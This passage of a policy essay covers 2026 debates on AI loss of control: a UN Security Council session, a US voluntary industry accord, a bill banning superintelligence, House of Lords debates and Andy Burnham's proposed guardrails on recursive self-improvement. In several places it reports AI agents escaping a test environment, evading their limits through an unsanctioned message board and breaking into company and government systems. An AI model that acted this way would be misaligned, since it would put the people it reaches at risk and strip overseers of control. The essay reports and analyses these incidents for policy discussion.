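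Hoffmann is less fair to the rest of the speech. Guterres proposed independent oversight and a common framework, which are mechanisms, if vague ones, while Trump proposed none at the UN. Treating the two men as mirror images also hides a disagreement that better engineering cannot settle. Even if everyone agreed on how to control an AI system, they would still have to decide who could order a developer to use that method and whether to wait until it was ready, and they could reasonably disagree about both.

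Still, as Hoffmann had noticed, anyone who followed the day through the headlines could learn what Trump and Guterres thought of each other's position without learning what an agent had done in July or what would have prevented it.

### The Security Council, 23 September

France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and called a meeting on AI and international security. The Council had debated AI in general in 2023, but this was its first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The four guest speakers were Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

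Bengio told the ambassadors that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He acknowledged that many people thought the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. He then rejected the argument that had persuaded Coxon's colleagues to stay in their jobs. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, but a product of the companies' own choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said, and he argued that they were able to.

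He is right that no law of physics forces a company to train its next model. But a company that holds back does little good if its rivals carry on, and if it falls behind, it also loses its influence over them. That is a reason for governments to make every company slow down together, but it is a weak excuse for companies that have never asked for such a rule. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the four guests wanted.

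| Speaker | Main worry | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control | Licences for frontier AI, a shared definition of an AI incident and a system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Systems that nobody can show to be safe | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing weaknesses |
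| Amodei | Misuse, especially for biological weapons, and loss of control | Narrow agreements that every country can accept, ways to verify them, and common safety tests |
| Delangue | Powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did, and more open-source AI |

Although his company had been the victim of the July hack, Delangue gave the strongest warning against fear, saying that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human should not drive decisions. Altman's rule was the most demanding on paper, though he did not ask the Council to enforce it. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. If Hubinger was right that nobody had a plan for aligning superintelligence, that rule would forbid building it.

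Three of the four guests ran AI companies, and none represented workers, consumers or any other part of the public. But the meeting was open, so people could check who asked for what. They still cannot do that for the discussions at Bletchley Park.

### What China and the other governments wanted

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) sums up the session as the United States refusing international controls and China calling for shared governance.

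The summary is accurate, but it makes China's position sound more focused on safety than it was. According to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua, Ambassador Fu Cong began with trade. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, and condemned exclusive "small circles" that force others to pick a side, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main channel for governing AI. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed in 2025 and had since been set up in Shanghai.

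Fu insisted that humans must always keep the power of final decision, but he was discussing military AI. In 2023 his predecessor wanted people to be able to press a pause button at critical moments. In 2026 Fu did not mention a pause button, while the American mentioned it and rejected the idea.

France's foreign minister said that AI's abilities must not develop faster than people's capacity to understand and control them, according to another Xinhua report in Chinese. Taken literally, this was the strongest demand any government made that day, because the UN panel had just reported that control was already lagging behind AI's abilities. The same Xinhua report says Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that human control came first, but wanted each state to decide on it for itself. That approach is poorly suited to a system that can break into computers in another country. Australia's prime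 minister disclosed such a case that day, in which one of OpenAI's agents had accessed a government database of health statistics.

All four guests had asked for better reporting of AI incidents, and governments made the most progress on this request. Xi Jinping was in Washington the same week, and he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for handling such incidents. It was a modest step, like the Cold War hotlines, but it required both leaders to accept that an AI incident might be serious enough to need one. Trump played down the agreement a few days later, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

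A group of heads of state also issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded on 28 September that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement. Guterres returned to the Security Council on 24 November to ask for common baselines for frontier AI. He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned people's trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also praised a new UN dialogue for giving "every country a voice", although governments speak for their countries there, and many of their citizens may disagree.

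### "Tremendous self-policing"

On 29 September, Trump invited the heads of the industry to lunch at the White House. Amodei, Elon Musk and Altman, who was absent, had called for safety measures to catch up, while Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down fears of runaway AI, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. It had also just disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies.

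Trump and six tech executives signed a voluntary accord on AI development. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", outside auditors to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to review the findings. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters. He called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort.

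The accord's internal controls and outside audits are hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is a hoax. One explanation is that the accord was meant to reassure worried voters. NPR described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology, and Trump also used it to announce measures that he expected to make data centres popular. But the accord goes beyond reassurance in one place. Although Trump had promised that morning never to stifle AI, the document he signed left room for regulating it, with the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

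The accord was a weak safeguard against losing control of AI. It imposed only a moral obligation, with no penalty for breaking it, and some companies were already doing part of what they promised. None of the steps would slow a company down if its rivals kept going, which was the problem Amodei had raised two weeks earlier. He told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that companies should be trusted so much to police themselves after the summer's hacks. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought more favourably of the accord, saying it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

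In May, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed a White House working group on AI as an admission that big technology companies could not regulate themselves. By September, the White House was praising the companies for regulating themselves.

A reporter tried to ask Trump about the contradiction, but White House staff started to clear the room as he began a question about the "hoax" remark, and he got no answer. Wilkins treats this as an escape but also says the event was already winding down, so it is weak evidence that Trump was avoiding the question.

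### Testing that the public cannot see

Trump's promise never to stifle AI was also hard to reconcile with what his government had done in June. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

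As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since criminals and rival companies would also read any published results. But officials could keep the results secret and still say what they test for, who decides, and what would make them block a model. A licensing law of the kind Bengio wanted would have to state its criteria, and companies and citizens could challenge them. Under the present arrangement, the public could not find out whether the president's own testers agreed with his statement that there was nothing to fear.

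### A bill to ban superintelligence

Members of Congress were under pressure from voters to slow AI down, AFP reported, mainly because of fears that it would replace workers and upend society. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than most of their colleagues and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would

- outlaw superintelligent AI;
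- outlaw systems that have any of a list of "precursor" traits;
- pause the development of advanced AI;
- create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule. Sanders and Casar named several, which gave critics details to attack. The libertarian magazine Reason put its main objection in a headline, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

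The objection raises a real difficulty for any ban of this kind. A law that covered only finished superintelligence might take effect too late, when the system could already be beyond anyone's control. Legislators therefore have to prohibit something earlier, and the earlier they draw the line, the more likely they are to ban products that millions of people already use. A narrow list of prohibited traits would allow dangerous systems, while a broad one would make lawbreakers of ordinary software companies. Supporters of a ban need to say which of these mistakes they would rather make, and a public hearing would be a good place to ask them.

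Casar moved towards a narrower rule in November, when he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Brakel had asked companies to limit the same thing, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had wanted tools for pacing it. Recursive self-improvement is probably a better target because a ban would apply to how developers work, so nobody would have to decide whether a machine has become superintelligent. Inspectors would still have to judge how much human involvement is enough, since programmers already use AI to write code for new AI.

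The original bill has not become law. Members of Congress can introduce a bill to put a proposal on the record, but neither chamber has to debate it or vote on it. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). The headline is misleading, because under American law the president normally declares national emergencies, and Trump had already said that there wasn't one.

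## Britain in 2026: from debates in the House of Lords to the prime minister's warning

In January 2026, members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, twice debated the danger of an AI takeover. Ministers listened politely but promised little. By the end of November, AI agents had broken out of a test environment, and somebody had attacked a government department with the help of AI. Britain also had a different prime minister, who was warning that people might soon be unable to guarantee control of AI. The American president, meanwhile, was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

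### The MI5 warning

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, introduced the subject of autonomous AI cautiously in his threat update on 16 October 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, he mentioned the risk of "hype and scaremongering" and called himself a tech optimist on the whole. He said that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm, and that MI5 was "on the case".

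McCallum gave no new evidence and did not estimate how likely the danger was. His warning mattered because he was the head of MI5. Politicians who talk about machines escaping control risk sounding as if they are describing science fiction, but they can quote him to raise the subject as a matter of national security.

In 2025, ministers backed away from the AI law that Labour had promised in 2024. The Guardian reported in June that they had dropped plans for a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next parliamentary session. In December, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs that she preferred to act in specific areas rather than pass "a big all-encompassing bill".

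### The first debate, 8 January

Twelve peers and a minister debated McCallum's warning for 52 minutes, according to Hansard (2026). Lord Fairfax, who had asked for the debate, wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be only five years left to act, and Baroness Cass, an independent, feared there might be less.

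Baroness Kidron, another independent, said AI would evade control because people had designed systems "in which no one is responsible" and no one could intervene in time, not because it suddenly became clever. She linked this passive loss of control to Britain's dependence on American suppliers, and mentioned a £240 million defence contract for decision-making support that had just gone to Palantir. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI, but she also worried that people treat a computer's judgment as infallible, and gave the example of a council testing AI to predict floods.

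Baroness Harding, a Conservative, proposed an inquiry like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led from 1982 to 1984 on human fertilisation and embryo research. Warnock's committee recommended against experimenting on embryos beyond 14 days. This was well before anyone could keep them alive that long, and the rule has lasted about 40 years. Harding argued that nobody was asking what frontier models should do, although the AI Security Institute studies what they do.

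The precedent is attractive because Warnock drew a clear line before scientists could cross it. But Parliament did not enact the rule until 1990, and if Fairfax and Cass were right, there was no time for an inquiry on that schedule. British inspectors could also visit every laboratory that the 14-day rule covered, whereas most frontier AI companies are American.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He wanted regulators to deal with most AI at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He did not accept or reject any of Fairfax's three requests.

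### The case for a moratorium

On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026) records ten speeches before the minister's. Five speakers supported a moratorium or something close to it, and a sixth wanted one but thought it impossible for now. The other four thought a moratorium unworkable or preferred regulation.

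Hunt argued that AI companies would not restrain themselves, because each felt pressure from the others to go faster, so governments had to agree on limits. He thought they could, since neither Donald Trump's America nor China had any interest in losing control of its own military systems or infrastructure. He noted that countries had reached agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons in difficult times. He also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

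The common interest is a good reason to start talks, but it motivates only governments that think they might lose control. A government that expects its own systems to obey sees them mainly as an advantage over its rivals. The precedents are also less encouraging than they sounded. The American–Soviet treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles, probably the one Hunt had in mind, collapsed in 2019. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took until 2009 to be joined by every country, not two years as Clement-Jones told the House, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases it banned.

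Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited estimates of a 5% to 20% chance of existential catastrophe and said that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation. He called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope", however hard they would be to agree and enforce. The aviation comparison is a fair test of what risk people should accept, but it does not make a moratorium easier to enforce.

The Bishop of Hereford argued, without relying on probabilities, that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence. He noted that peers would be discussing assisted dying the next day, an issue on which people moved by love reach opposite conclusions and sometimes change their minds after listening to one another. He wanted a moratorium until developers could build wisdom and love into machines and shut those machines down safely. A developer might answer that a machine doesn't need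 to be wise if it reliably obeys wise people. That answer depends on the bishop's second condition, safe shutdown, which is also much easier to test than the first.

### The case against

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%, but objected that a moratorium would not bind the people he feared most. He said North Korea had managed to build nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and large, visible plants. He thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably take everything, so he feared North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first more than he feared mistakes in the West. He wanted heavy spending on monitoring and on research into kill switches, which Britain could then offer to the world.

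Markham argued against a "one-sided moratorium", but Hunt had asked for an international one. Cheating would be hard to detect under either, though it may be easier than Markham suggested. In the first debate, Lord Goldsmith had pointed out that the most advanced AI depends on chips made with specialised machines that are in short supply. Governments could monitor these machines, the chips and the data centres that use them. Markham's objection would be stronger if developers could train a powerful model without a large data centre.

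His prediction of a winner also assumes that the first country to build a superintelligence would control it. A country whose superintelligence escaped its control would not have won, whether that country was North Korea, Britain or the United States.

Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor at Oxford, had discussed a moratorium with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded it would be unenforceable. He backed Harding's idea of a commission and wanted the government to consult on regulating general AI. He said the consultation should consider a law forcing companies to give the AI Security Institute, which relied on voluntary agreements, access to their models. Lord Patel, an independent, worried about losing medical advances and preferred measured regulation with other countries.

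Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, said a moratorium was "highly desirable" but would not be possible while Trump was president. Her objection, unlike Markham's, could disappear with the next American election.

### The minister's reply

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not mention a moratorium in her reply. The reasons she gave for the government's existing policy amounted to a refusal:

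- Existing regulators could best judge the risks of AI in their own sectors.
- Nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, so policy should follow evidence.
- Britain was already working with other countries, including through a network of AI institutes that the AI Security Institute coordinated.
- Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI.

The first reason makes sense for a medical device or a bank's lending software, but not for a system that causes harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's agents did six months later when they escaped from a test. Lord Stevenson, a member of Lloyd's party, also doubted that Ofcom, the regulator for online services, could cope with its existing work, let alone superintelligence.

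Uncertainty is a fair reason not to write detailed rules too soon, but it equally supports Hunt's proposal to negotiate before the technology arrives. The competitiveness argument has the problem Hunt described, because every other government can make it too. Lloyd would not speculate about legislation but promised to tell the House about any new proposals.

### ControlAI and the speakers

Fairfax, Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, and Fairfax said it had helped him prepare his speech. Baroness Ritchie said she understood from its advisers' briefings that no technical solution was in sight. ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligence, licences for advanced AI, and proof of safety before companies release a system. By the time of the debates, more than 100 parliamentarians supported its campaign.

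The speeches shared a lot of material. Several peers quoted the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, and Goldsmith and Clement-Jones both quoted an admission by the head of Anthropic that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Cass said in the first debate that she could drop some of her quotations because the House had already heard them. Ten speeches that draw on one set of briefings are not independent assessments, so the number of worried speakers is weak evidence of what Parliament as a whole thought. The list of supporters is also weak evidence, because it includes only those of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses who agreed to join it.

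Briefings are normal, however, because peers have few staff. Baroness Browning, for example, read from one by a professional body for engineers. Fairfax said he had first raised the subject in the House in his twenties, long before ControlAI existed. Kidron, Bennett, Markham and Tarassenko all departed from the campaign's position, so ControlAI did not decide what people could say. Because ControlAI's help was disclosed, readers of Hansard could take it into account, although neither Fairfax nor Hunt mentioned who funds the group.

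AI companies also had access to the government. Hunt began his speech by welcoming a scheme to bring AI experts into government with $1 million from Meta, and Leong mentioned the government's agreements with the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford had been one of the main organisers of the Bletchley summit. In a letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), Onwurah asked ministers how they had assessed this conflict of interest. A parliamentary debate is less independent than it looks when a campaign group is behind many of the speeches, but people can at least read and dispute it.

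### A new prime minister and the July hack

Ministers became more alarmed during the spring, mainly about crime. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new AI models could do hacking work that once required rare expertise. According to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, and the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event. Ritchie thought this made Labour's promise of binding rules much easier to justify than in 2024, when the case relied heavily on what AI might do later.

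Andy Burnham became prime minister in the week of 23 July, as Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) noted for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in The House magazine, urged Burnham to prepare for the possibility that even AI's creators could not reliably control it.

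That month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah said the agents had got past their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked Narayan what the incident meant for British policy, whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough. Her questions were more precise than the peers' questions in January because she could ask about an actual incident. She gave Narayan two weeks to answer and said she would publish his reply.

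MPs also had trouble reaching the government's own experts. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the AI Security Institute that it was still waiting for confirmation of a meeting it had requested in July, almost two months earlier.

At Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His wording was cautious compared with that of an Anthropic researcher, who that day put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The report also cast doubt on the policy Lloyd had defended in January, when she called close collaboration with the companies the best way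 to proceed, because the government's testers may be unable to examine the most important systems if companies can withhold them.

Later that month, Burnham called for global AI principles at a business meeting near the UN General Assembly. On 13 October Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, opened an inquiry into AI safety as chair of another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of both companies, as well as Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) shows that a committee can do much more than a short debate, because the companies had to respond publicly to their critics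 on the same day.

### The prime minister's statement, 30 November

On Friday 27 November, someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The following Monday, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the Commons' other committees. He said the speed and nature of the attack showed that it had been "enabled using AI tools", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Officials had taken services offline as a precaution. Payments were continuing, and there was no evidence at that point that the attackers had taken personal data.

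Burnham also said that he had "something significant to say about AI" when Byrne asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI with no humans involved. In the same exchange, he called that day "the start of a new conversation about AI" (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

The fullest official account is the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. This is recursive self-improvement, and he used the term. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and proposed four guardrails:

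- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers share what they know and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

He intends to make these the basis of a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries. In Britain, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on using AI's opportunities and managing it safely. The government's latest budget had already added £500 million for testing frontier AI and improving cyber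 defences.

Only the first guardrail bears directly on takeover, and it describes a result rather than a rule. Officials had just told Burnham that there were "no known methods" of ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, so if governments applied the guardrail strictly, developers could not release any current frontier model. If governments treated it as an aim, companies could accept it and carry on as before. Burnham did not say whether he meant it as a strict requirement or an aim.

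The second and third guardrails are more practical. If they became law, they would address the problem Davey raised, but for now Burnham was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with testing.

### The institute's letter

Burnham read parts of the AI Security Institute's advice to the committee and had it published the same afternoon. The four-page letter was dated 29 November, the day before (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Burnham*, Self (2026) quotes the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, as writing that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

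*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the company figures they cited. OpenAI had valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, and Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development. Both figures describe a large contribution by AI to work that people still direct, so they are evidence of a trend towards recursive self-improvement but don't show that it has arrived.

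De Zoete and Burnikell believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". They were just as unsure whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. That doesn't show the techniques will fail, but it is probably reason enough not to rely on them.

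Burnham's own summary, that the world was approaching a tipping point, was firmer than his advisers' statement that development could outpace control. He did read out the passage on uncertainty from their letter, which is public. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) is slightly broader as a title than what he said, which was that systems "could build themselves without human control".

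He also used "tipping point" for two different things. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that he told MPs AI was already at a point where it "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". People who use AI to break into a benefits office cause that sort of harm, but they still control their tools. The attack was evidence of misuse and did not by itself make recursive self-improvement more likely.

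### The first responses

Byrne welcomed the principles and pointed out that his committee had set out many of them in a report a fortnight earlier. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and to Hassabis two days before the hearing, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Downing Street announced what he had asked them, including how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do, but not what they answered.

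The Manchester summit is not due until November 2027, and Barker thought the schedule could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office. De Zoete and Burnikell gave a better reason to worry about the date in the institute's letter. They warned that progress could become extremely fast, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it had begun. Governments that wait a year to agree on a principle could therefore be too late to apply it.

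The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted a G20 deal in 2027. American consent may be harder to get than an earlier date, because the G20 works by consensus and Trump had rejected global control of AI at the UN in September. A text that Trump would sign might be as vague as the Bletchley Declaration.

### Debate, incidents and official advice

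The January debates did not change the government's position quickly, if they changed it at all. Lloyd gave much the same answer on 29 January as Leong had on 8 January, and both cited the 30 tested models and the £15 million for research. Burnham's announcement ten months later fell well short of what the peers had wanted.

| Peers' requests, January | Downing Street's announcement, 30 November |
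|---|---|
| Recognise that superintelligence threatens extinction | A warning that people might be unable to guarantee control of self-improving AI |
| Seek an international prohibition or moratorium | A G20 compact on human control |
| Prevent its development in Britain | No such measure |
| Consider forcing companies to open models for testing | A request for transparency and an offer of testing |
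| Set up an inquiry like Warnock's | A Cabinet committee |

Official advice more plausibly explains the warning. Burnham attributed it to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies over the preceding days, and its main subject, recursive self-improvement, was also the subject of the institute's letter. The cyberattack three days earlier probably explains some of the urgency and the review he ordered of departments' defences. It cannot explain the G20 plan, because Byrne said in his question that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of the presidency.

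The ministers who declined in January served under Burnham's predecessor, and Burnham might have taken a different view even without the hack and the letter. But in September he only acknowledged risks to national security and called for global principles, so the change of prime minister alone does not explain what he said in November.

Parliament contributed more through its committees than through the Lords debates. Onwurah and Byrne used the July incident and the departures from AI companies to put specific questions to people who had to answer them. Peers had asked similar questions earlier, but there was no British emergency then and ministers could put off answering. Byrne says his report anticipated many of Burnham's principles. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, MPs may have influenced the guardrails.

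### The public's place in the guardrails

In 2023 Rishi Sunak promised not to hide the risks of AI from the public. Burnham went further by publishing his officials' advice the day after it was dated and proposing openness as an international rule. The second guardrail entitles people to know about the risks, and the fourth would give them grounds for confidence, but neither lets them decide anything. Under the first, AI should do "what we want", but the guardrail does not specify who "we" are or what happens when people want different things.

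Burnham's answer seems to be representative government, since he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". That is reasonable in a parliamentary democracy, and better than leaving the matter to companies. But voters could not choose between policies on superintelligence at the 2024 election, and Burnham became prime minister without another election. Cabinet committees meet in private, and governments will negotiate the compact among themselves. His announcement included no public consultation, citizens' assembly or parliamentary vote on how much risk to accept.

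Burnham wrote to the MPs again that evening (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026), continuing the conversation he had promised, at least with Parliament. Two days later, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of another cyberattack.

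## Citizens' assemblies and official consultations on AI, and whether they asked about takeover

Andy Burnham had not put his guardrails for AI to a citizens' assembly when he announced them in November 2026. He could have learned from the assemblies and consultations on AI that governments, universities and campaigners had been running for three years, though very little of that work concerned takeover. Judging by the questions and results their organisers published, none of the five exercises below asked participants whether anyone should build superintelligence, or what chance of losing control of AI they would accept.

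| Exercise | Convener | Participants | Length | Where takeover came in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | Connected by Data, a campaign | 11 people, drawn by lot | About a week | Not in the main recommendations |
| Citizens' panel, Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60 people, drawn by lot | Three weekends | Not in the three set questions |
| Citizens' Assembly on AI, Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL AI Center and University of Geneva | 40 volunteers, drawn by lot | Four days | In a survey beforehand, but in none of the 20 proposals |
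| Engaged California, 2026 | State government | Any resident | Launched in May, results in October | Only as general rules on safe use |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2026 | United Nations | Over 3,000 people, mostly from governments and organisations | Two days | In a scientific report at the opening |

Polls show that many people worry about AI, but polling gives only a broad indication of which rules the public wants (Frazier 2026, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*). Nobody yet knows what a representative group would conclude about takeover after hearing from people who fear it and people who don't.

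### London and Brussels

The People's Panel on AI met in London during the week of the Bletchley summit. Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the letter that called the summit a closed-door event, convened the panel partly to show that ministers could have included the public. The eleven members attended talks at the AI Fringe, a series of events alongside the summit, and then recommended training to help workers adapt and a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part in it. The government had not commissioned the panel, and by the time it reported, ministers had already agreed on the Bletchley Declaration.

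The Belgian government organised a longer exercise when it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), organisers posted 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people, with extra places for those under 25. Each member received €320, and only three dropped out. The organisers put three questions to them:

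- How did they see the further development of AI in Europe?
- What risks and opportunities did it bring?
- What should European politicians and companies concentrate on over the next five years?

Members saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, chose their own sub-themes and questioned experts. They agreed on nine messages on subjects from jobs and deepfakes to global agreements.

Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, two researchers who observed the panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that by asking how AI should develop, the organisers assumed that it would and left members little room to question whether it should. That is true of the first question, but a member worried about losing control of AI could have said so in answer to the second.

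A bigger obstacle was the organisers' decision not to explain how AI works, because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological". This is sensible if the aim is to avoid overwhelming sixty people with technical detail. But members who have not learned how developers train a model, or why it might not do what its developers intended, are poorly placed to judge a warning that it could resist correction.

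The members nevertheless wrote a good deal about what officials call passive loss of control. They wanted people to be involved throughout an automated decision, not only at the end, and every profession to keep enough knowledge to take over if an AI system failed. They were surprisingly permissive on defence, where they could accept a machine making a decision as long as people controlled the data it used and stepped in at the input stage. That would leave nobody able to stop the machine once it had decided.

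At the closing event in May 2024, Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, called for "transparent places to discuss" AI, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the beEU final event*. The Belgian presidency acknowledged in a press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act. The panel could do little about this because negotiators had agreed on the Act two months before the panel first met.

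### The Swiss assembly, from the draw to the proposals

The assembly at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, is the best documented of these exercises. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those offered to attend for four days.

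People who volunteer for four days of discussion differ from those who don't, so the organisers weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to their targets for age, sex, education and political position. About 17% of the volunteers with a university-level degree got a seat, compared with 28% of the others.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
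|---|---|---|---|
| University-level degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The weights applied to the 177 volunteers correct only for characteristics the organisers measured. If people who found AI boring or frightening threw the letter away, the weights could not correct for their absence.

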